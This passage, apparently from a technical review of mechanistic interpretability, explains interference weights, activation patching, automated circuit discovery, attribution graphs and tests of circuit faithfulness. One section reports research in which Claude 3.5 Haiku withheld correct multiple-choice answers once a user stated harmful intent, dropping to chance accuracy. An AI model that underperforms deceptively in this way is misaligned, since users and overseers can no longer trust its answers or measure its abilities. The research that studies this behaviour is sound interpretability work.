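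In the three-feature example, suppose an earlier component writes the French direction and a later one reads the code direction. The virtual weight between them is the dot product of the two directions, −0.5, even if the model learned no relation between French and code. In that case, the weight comes only from fitting three directions into a plane. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an earlier note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes such weights as real connections that are essentially noise, since they raise the loss or at least don't lower it.

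In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code, with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced the MLP with 4,096 learned features using a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input. They then wrote out every direct connection among tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred for each original parameter.

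Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths nearly always outweigh it, and when it does affect a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Anyone who read the circuit from the largest weights would therefore be misled into thinking that the model had learned a strange rule about "INutions".

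Turner and colleagues separated useful weights from noise with two measures. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, and a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output at all, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average over text of Var_p(a)

Here a lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance is weighted by the model's probabilities p. The variance is zero if the weight raises every logit equally, because the probabilities don't change, and tiny if the weight raises only a token that was almost impossible. By this measure, "utions" scores about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". The top two are "T" and "E", both plausible continuations of a word in capitals.

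Large weights were sometimes helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were on pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages had its largest weights on tokens in Arabic script. Another feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs came from the position in the text. A second path through attention nearly cancelled those inputs, and the weight from the line-break token itself was hard to pick out among many weak ones. A person could have labelled this feature correctly and still misread what causes it to activate.

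Filtering the weights by effectiveness helped, but it did not leave a readable program. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit for loss), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining 15% still amounts to some 50 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but the middle range was a mix of helpful and harmful ones. In a random sample of all the weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. By a less demanding standard, an estimated 2.43% of the weights would be enough to account for 90% of the total helpfulness, although this assumes that the effects of removing many weights add up.

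The density may partly reflect the choice of units. Turner and colleagues think that a better set of features could make the same model much sparser, and they say that several of their transcoder's features are polysemantic. The model had also seen fewer than 100 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training ended, so longer training might have removed some of the noise. But the weight from "IN" to "utions" doesn't depend on their choice of features, since it runs from a token to a logit without passing through the MLP. Connections between neurons should have a similar problem, because they pass through the same narrow stream. One way to avoid many interference weights is to trace only the connections that are active on a single prompt, instead of trying to read all of them at once.

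## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

A circuit study starts from one behaviour, such as naming a country's capital, and looks for the parts of the model that produce it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that several earlier circuit papers had followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a measure of success. They divide the model into a graph of parts, remove every part they can without losing the behaviour, and work out what the remaining parts do. Usually they repeat these steps with slightly different prompts or a finer graph until they are satisfied with the explanation.

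### Choosing a behaviour and a graph

The model has to perform the behaviour reliably, or there may be no single mechanism to find. In the indirect-object task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The behaviour should also be narrow, because a vague one probably involves several circuits at once. A typical example is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. Researchers measure this as the total probability of endings above 17 minus that of the rest.

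The nodes of the graph can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, the separate queries, keys and values of each head, single neurons, or dictionary features. Researchers can also give each token position its own nodes. Edges can also connect distant layers, because every component adds its output to the same residual stream. Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with something coarse, such as the whole residual stream at each layer and position, and moving to smaller parts once it is clear where to look.

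### Clean, corrupt and patched runs

To locate the important parts, researchers compare two prompts that differ in one respect. Rai and colleagues use "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". Activation patching then takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the France prompt and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupt run, it receives the Italy prompt and predicts "Rome".
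3. In the patched run, it receives the Italy prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the France prompt.

If the patched run moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two countries. The usual measure is the logit difference, LD, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the clean result:

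recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupt run and 2 in the patched run, the recovery is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75%. Repeating the patched run for every head or layer maps where the information is.

The map shows only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about capital cities, so patching between them cannot find the parts that recognise English or a question about capitals. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the choice of prompts with "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the parts that process the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian locates the parts that represent the language. To find what determines which fact the model retrieves, they would compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".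 They recommend small differences between prompts for exploring a model and a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit.

### What to put in place of an activation

The replacement value does not have to come from a second prompt. Four kinds are common:

| Ablation | Replacement value | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Later layers may rely on the component's usual average |
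| Mean | The component's average over many prompts | The average may resemble no real activation |
| Noise | The original activation, or the input embeddings, plus random numbers | The noise may break unrelated mechanisms |
| Resampling | The component's activation on another prompt | It reveals only what differs between the prompts |

The mean of a set of activations may be a value the model has never produced. For example, the average of the seven points on the circle of weekdays is at the centre, where there is no day. If this mean replaces an activation, a drop in performance could come from the unusual value instead of the missing information. Resampling avoids this problem by using an activation the model produces on another prompt, though the combination of activations from the two prompts can still be unusual.

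Adding noise to a prompt and swapping its subject can lead to different conclusions about which layers matter. Earlier researchers added noise to the subject of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and concluded that the model recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of prompts, but replaced the subject with a different one instead of adding noise. The peak around layer 16 almost disappeared, and across different versions of the test it was two to five times higher with noise. They do not call the earlier result an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks swaps gave the sharper peak. But they prefer swaps because a prompt about a different subject is still normal input for the model.

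### Logit difference or probability

The logit difference suits transformers because each component adds its contribution to the logits. Probability can make two components that each add 2 to the logit difference look very different in importance, because the change in probability also depends on the starting point. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only plausible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 increases the probability of "Paris" from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

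Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the corrupt run, the probability of "Paris" is already close to zero, so a component that lowers it further barely changes it. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names in the indirect-object task, they found both of the main heads that oppose the correct name using logit difference, but only one using probability.

The logit difference has its own weakness, since it also rises when the wrong answer becomes less likely. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that "Paris" and "Rome" get equal logits. The logit difference rises from −4 to 0, and the formula gives 50% recovery even though the patch has restored no information about France. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several measures and checking the individual logits. They trust the logit difference most when the measures give different results.

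### Why removing a part and restoring it give different answers

The France example restores a clean activation in a corrupt run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. It tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The reverse, noising, puts a corrupt activation into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary. The two can pick out different components, as a small circuit shows. Let component C produce the answer from the outputs of A and B:

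| Circuit | Restoring one part in a corrupt run | Removing one part from a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | Only C has an effect | A, B and C each have an effect |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | A, B and C each have an effect | Only C has an effect |

Restoring A has no effect in the AND circuit because B is still corrupt, and removing A has no effect in the OR circuit because B alone is enough to produce the output.

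Heimersheim and Nanda invent an example of an AND circuit, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupt prompt consists of random words, restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", because that activation already reflects both words. Restoring only the head's output fails because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who used only denoising would therefore report a circuit of one neuron, while noising would also reveal the head and both words.

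Real models have something like OR circuits too. When researchers disable a component, others sometimes make up for part of the loss. A 2023 study of this "Hydra effect" found that they made up for about 70% of it. At that rate, removing a component that adds 1 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.3, making the component seem much less important than it is.

### Following one connection at a time

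Patching a component changes everything that depends on it, so it does not show which later component uses the information. Path patching changes the activation only along chosen routes. For example, head A might affect the output C only through head B. Or A might affect C directly, while B also reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching can give the same result in both cases. Patching only the direct route from A to C changes the output in the second case but not in the first.

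### Automating the search

Testing thousands of edges by hand takes a long time. Conmy and colleagues automated the work with ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It starts at the output and moves back towards the input:

1. Replace the value passing along one edge with its value on a corrupt prompt.
2. Measure how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
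3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat for the other edges into that node, and then for earlier nodes.

For the task about the years of a war, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and the results varied with the corrupt prompts and the measure. On two tiny transformers that implement known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from corrupt prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Resampling, the usual choice, therefore isn't safe to prefer for every model.

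ACDC also needs a separate forward pass for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effects of all the edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model forwards on the clean and corrupt prompts, and then once backwards to get the gradient of the measure L with respect to each edge's activation e:

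score = (e_corrupt − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

If the activation along an edge is a single number that falls by 0.5 and the gradient is 3, the predicted change in L is −1.5. The edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, form the circuit.

EAP recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Its estimates of the effects of patching were still poor. On a task about completing Python documentation, they correlated only weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice the true size on average. Rough estimates can still rank the important edges near the top, but hand-found circuits are imperfect, so matching them is limited evidence that EAP finds the right edges. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

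A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) explains that the gradient can therefore be close to zero when a component has reached its maximum effect, even if the component is essential. Suppose L equals an activation x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one, patching lowers L by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

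*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages gradients from several points between the clean and corrupt inputs. In the example, the gradients at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 1, 0 and 0. Their average, 1/3, times the change of −3 gives the correct answer, −1. EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP did.

| Method | Model runs needed to score the edges | What it measures |
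|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge, so roughly 32,000 for GPT-2 Small | The actual effect of each patch |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | An estimate from one gradient |
| EAP-IG | A forward and a backward pass for each intermediate point, besides recording the activations | An estimate from averaged gradients |

These counts apply to one pair of prompts or one batch. None of the three methods shows what the selected parts do, so researchers still have to interpret them separately.

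### How GPT-2 Small finds the indirect object

Wang and colleagues located and interpreted a circuit mostly by hand. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit's 26 attention heads fall into seven classes. This table lists the main heads in each, roughly in the order in which information passes through them:

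| Kind of head | Main heads | Position where it acts | Where it attends | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | A record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 2 | Second "John" | First "John" | The position of the earlier "John" |
| Induction | 2 | Second "John" | "went" | The same position, found through the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Second "John" | A signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
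| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Varies | A substitute for disabled name movers |

Three weaker heads of the duplicate-token and induction kinds bring the total to 26.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. Their corrupt sentences had the same grammar but used three unrelated names with none repeated, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". They used path patching to corrupt each head's direct route to the logits, and three late heads had the largest positive contributions. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the correct name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to.

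Wang and colleagues also tested whether the name mover heads copy whatever name they attend to. They took the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP layer, and passed it through a head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that name. They then converted the result to logits. A head's copy score is the percentage of names that appear among the top five tokens in this test. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Since these heads copy names in general, the preference for Mary over John must come mainly from where they attend.

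Wang and colleagues therefore looked next for what controls the name movers' attention. By patching the routes into the name movers' queries, they identified the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. When they corrupted these routes, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". In further experiments, they separated two signals from the S-inhibition heads, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. The position signal had the larger effect.

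The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", not the first, so they must get the earlier position from other heads. Wang and colleagues traced this information to the duplicate-token and induction heads. They patched these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with a different position signal, and the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the names but kept the positions the same, it fell less than 8% as much. The heads thus pass along the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. Induction heads normally copy the token they attend to, which here would be "went", so a head's usual job can be a misleading guide to its role in a particular circuit.

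Wang and colleagues also found an OR circuit. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name. They selected eight of these heads as backup name movers. Four behave much like name movers even when nothing is disabled, while the others attend to both names or to John. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

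The account leaves out most of what the MLPs do. Disabling any one of the MLPs after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues also didn't establish how the induction heads produce the position signal.

A quicker search would have missed much of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, swapping the second "John" for "Mary" and measuring the logit difference. They detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, but only one of the three name movers and neither of the main duplicate-token heads. When they used noise instead of swapped names, they detected one of those duplicate-token heads. But noise also made a weaker duplicate-token head, which helps on normal sentences, seem harmful, probably because it disrupted the head's attention. Every head they detected belongs to Wang and colleagues' circuit.

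### Tracing features with a replacement model

Whole attention heads are coarse units, and researchers learn little about MLPs from a circuit of heads. Dictionary features are finer, but each is usually a combination of many neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that following a feature through an MLP means accounting for the nonlinear function in each of those neurons, which can make the circuit too large to use. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, lets researchers trace connections between features without going through the neurons.

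Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(l) = JumpReLU( W_enc(l) x(l) )

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), for k ≤ l

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) lists the feature strengths at that layer, and ŷ(l) is the imitation of the MLP's output. Training penalises both inaccurate imitation and having many active features.

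A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases, since it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy with an average of 79 active features and describes this as consistent with those results.

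A stand-in model that is often wrong cannot be used to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues add error terms equal to the difference between the original model's MLP outputs and the stand-in's imitations of them. They also copy the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original model and keep them fixed. The corrected stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it does not show that the two models compute the output in the same way.

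Fixing these values makes the effect of one feature on the next linear. The strength of the edge from feature s to feature t is

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of the earlier feature and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the linear routes between them. If a feature for Dallas has a strength of 2 and its weight to a feature for Texas is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the Texas feature's input. An inactive feature has a strength of zero and adds nothing, which removes a large share of the interference weights from view.

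An attribution graph shows these edges for one prompt. Its nodes are input tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove nodes with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. They then manually group features with similar roles, which makes the graph readable but depends on the researcher's judgement.

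### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

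The attribution graph contained evidence of both a longer route through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin". In the longer route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features together promoted "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer route in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. They then traced the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

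The changed answers are the best evidence, because some of the effects on other features are bound to match the graph when the method keeps earlier activations fixed. The experiments also required strong interventions on whole groups of features. They show that the state affects the answer, but not how much of the answer normally depends on the longer route.

Researchers can now make such graphs for open models with the library described in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The nodes can also be neurons instead of dictionary features. Ameisen and colleagues got better results from cross-layer transcoders than from single neurons with weak activations removed, but said that neurons could still produce useful graphs. Later work by Arora and colleagues on sparse neuron circuits strengthens the case for trying neurons.

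### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs take the attention weights as given, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it does not show that the head attended to that word because it followed "Aunt", which is the central step in an induction circuit. For this simple case, an older analysis of attention heads explains more.

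Error terms leave other gaps, since nothing in the graph explains where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell what had led to the refusal. A transcoder trained on ordinary text may reconstruct such unusual prompts badly.

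The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and do not appear in the graph, although their suppression helps the model answer. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and someone who looked only at the Jordan graph would have no reason to search for it.

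The transcoder can hide steps as well. When Ameisen and colleagues traced an analogy about Copenhagen with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a chain of seven steps through similar Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features in the first layer. The merged graph is much easier to read, but it gets the mechanism wrong if the original model strengthens the signal layer by layer.

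### Why Claude withheld correct answers

Attention is essential in multiple-choice questions, where the model has to find the right option and copy its letter. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, studied how attention works when Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds an answer. They wrote 129 two-option questions, then added a statement that the user intended to do something harmful. Adding the statement lowered Claude's accuracy from 100% to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

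Goel and colleagues considered three explanations: Claude might no longer represent the right option as correct, it might select that option and reverse the choice later, or something might stop it from selecting the option. In 93% of cases, a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, which counts against the first explanation. But the attention heads that normally copy the correct letter often attended more to the wrong option, so the error arose in the attention step, not in a later reversal.

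To see why, the researchers examined which pairs of features raise or lower these heads' attention. One feature, active when Claude refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative, interacted strongly and negatively with features that detect harm. At one typical head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. This lowered attention to the right option and made the two options harder to tell apart. Accuracy near 50% fits this account better than it fits a rule of always choosing the wrong answer.

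Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result. The second experiment is much stronger evidence that the feature acts through attention, because the first might only have made Claude less inclined to refuse anything.

The other half of the mechanism is less clear. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option did not reliably restore the correct answer, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Claude may detect harm with several features across many layers, so suppressing one may not be enough. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not explain. They present the work as preliminary and don't yet know how the behaviour arose. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered all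 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. Later training may have created the mechanism or adapted an existing one.

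## Testing whether a claimed circuit is right

Methods such as ACDC return a circuit for almost any behaviour, so researchers need separate tests of whether the circuit matches what the model does. The usual test is to disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour persists. A circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts that the model uses. Its score can also vary greatly with the details of the test.

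### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues found their indirect-object circuit by working backwards from GPT-2 Small's output, and they proposed three criteria for judging it. All three use F, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. F(M) is the value for the whole model, and F(C) is the value for the circuit alone. To measure F(C), they replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output over the corrupt sentences, which have three unrelated names.

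A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The whole model's logit difference was 3.56. The circuit's was 3.10, which is 0.46 lower and 87% of the model's. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running, so the circuit's result measures what the 26 heads can do with the MLPs' help.

Faithfulness is not enough if the model has backups. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, A and B, and either one alone gives a logit difference of 4. A circuit consisting only of A is perfectly faithful, because F(M) and F(C) are both 4. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when researchers remove the same parts, K, from both:

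incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K contains only A, the circuit's score falls to 0 but the model's stays at 4, because B still works. The incompleteness is therefore 4, which means the circuit is missing something. A complete circuit has low incompleteness whichever of its parts are in K.

Minimality requires every part v of the circuit to matter. If a circuit contains both copies, removing a part of A has no effect, because B takes over. Researchers can therefore remove some other parts K first and then measure the effect of v:

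minimality(v) = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

Once B has been removed, removing an essential part of A lowers the score from 4 to 0. A part passes if at least one choice of K gives a large value.

Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues could not check completeness on all of them. They tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search for the worst case. The first two gave low incompleteness, but the greedy search found subsets with incompleteness of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, and they were left unexplained. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the score by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

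"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it looked better on faithfulness alone. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete.

Researchers can also test a circuit by using it to predict mistakes on new inputs. This circuit depends on detecting which name appears twice, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day". The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. The rate was 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John, the name that already appeared twice, so the extra length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the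 circuit.

### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. They then scored the indirect-object circuit again, changing only the details of the test:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
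| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts instead of dividing the two overall averages | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges at those positions, which best matches that description, the median score was well over 100%. That means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

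Averaging the scores of individual prompts can give a different result from comparing totals. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both add up to 5 and the circuit scores 100%. Scored separately, the prompts get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A score of 87% therefore does not mean that the circuit keeps about 87% of the logit difference on a typical sentence. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

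Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so a circuit tested with zeros must also contain the mechanism that makes the model output a name.

Miller and colleagues showed the same thing in models whose correct circuit is known. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One Tracr model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so this test excludes the edge from the circuit. A test that replaces the activation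 with zeros includes the edge, because the zeros break the model.

Conmy and colleagues treated the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct answer, even when their search method, ACDC, used activations from other prompts. This mismatch explains why ACDC seemed to do badly with such activations. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits using the same kind of ablation as the search, ACDC and two other methods recovered them perfectly. Matching a "true" circuit is therefore good evidence only if both circuits come from the same kind of ablation.

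### Parts that take over from others

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training produced the backup name movers. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that other layers compensate for a disabled attention layer even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for every attention head in Pythia-1B, using 1 million tokens of the kind of text the model was trained on. For each head, it compared the head's direct contribution to a logit with how much that logit changed when the head was ablated. If the logit changes less than the direct contribution, something else has made up the difference. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, including heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them. The repair was imperfect, so ablating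 the heads still caused a small but noticeable change.

Ablating one part of a model can understate its importance if other parts can replace it. To avoid this, researchers can compare the effect of ablating the part with its direct contribution, or disable likely backups at the same time.

### Patches that work along an unused direction

Instead of replacing a whole activation, researchers can patch it along a single direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a suitable direction, v, by adjusting it until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. If v has length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

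h_patched = h_B + [(h_A − h_B) · v] v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work even if the model does not normally use the direction. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network sends the input through the third unit. The first unit also varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is always zero, but changing it would change the output. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

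The patch works perfectly, but only because it switches on a unit that is never active in normal use. Fully replacing the first two units gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task. They used DAS to look for information about the order of the names in the layer-8 MLP, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the circuit. Patching along the learned direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%. The MLP's output matrix maps part of this direction to zero, so that part cannot affect the output by itself. When they removed it, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

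For comparison, they learned a direction in the residual stream just after the heads that pass on this information. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, which means the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the direction's inactive part, so this direction passed the check that the MLP direction had failed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network partly supports the first objection, because Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the input. Makelov and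 colleagues reply that a similar change in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

Comparing the effect of patching one direction with that of patching the whole activation can give a useful warning, but it isn't conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the whole residual stream reduced the logit difference by 123.6%, and that even the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted there had a larger effect. Checking for unusually large activations may not help either, since a patch along one direction never moves the activation further than a full replacement would. The best safeguard is to trace how the direction affects later parts of the model, as Makelov and colleagues did for the residual stream.

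### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of a circuit should list its parts and state what each one computes. Causal scrubbing tests such a hypothesis by making every replacement it permits. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers replace activations with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then check whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the duplicate-token heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. Swapping their output between two sentences that repeat different names in the same place should then leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If a part is irrelevant according to the hypothesis, replacing its activation with one from any other input should also make no difference. If the behaviour gets worse after these swaps, either a swapped part carries something that the hypothesis left out or the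 hypothesis is wrong about which inputs are equivalent.

A vague hypothesis passes this test more easily. If it treats no two inputs as equivalent, it permits no swaps and passes automatically. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many different inputs to be swapped.

The test can also require too much computation. Miller and colleagues explain that in the strict version, researchers have to separate every path from the input to the output, and that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. GPT-2 Small has 24 attention and MLP blocks, and a path can go through or around each one, which makes nearly 17 million paths even counting all the heads in a layer as one block.

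### Benchmarks with known or shared answers

Shared benchmarks at least ensure that researchers compare methods on the same task with the same ablations. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for finding circuits and another for finding particular variables inside a model. The circuit track starts from a version of faithfulness:

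f(k) = [m(C_k) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

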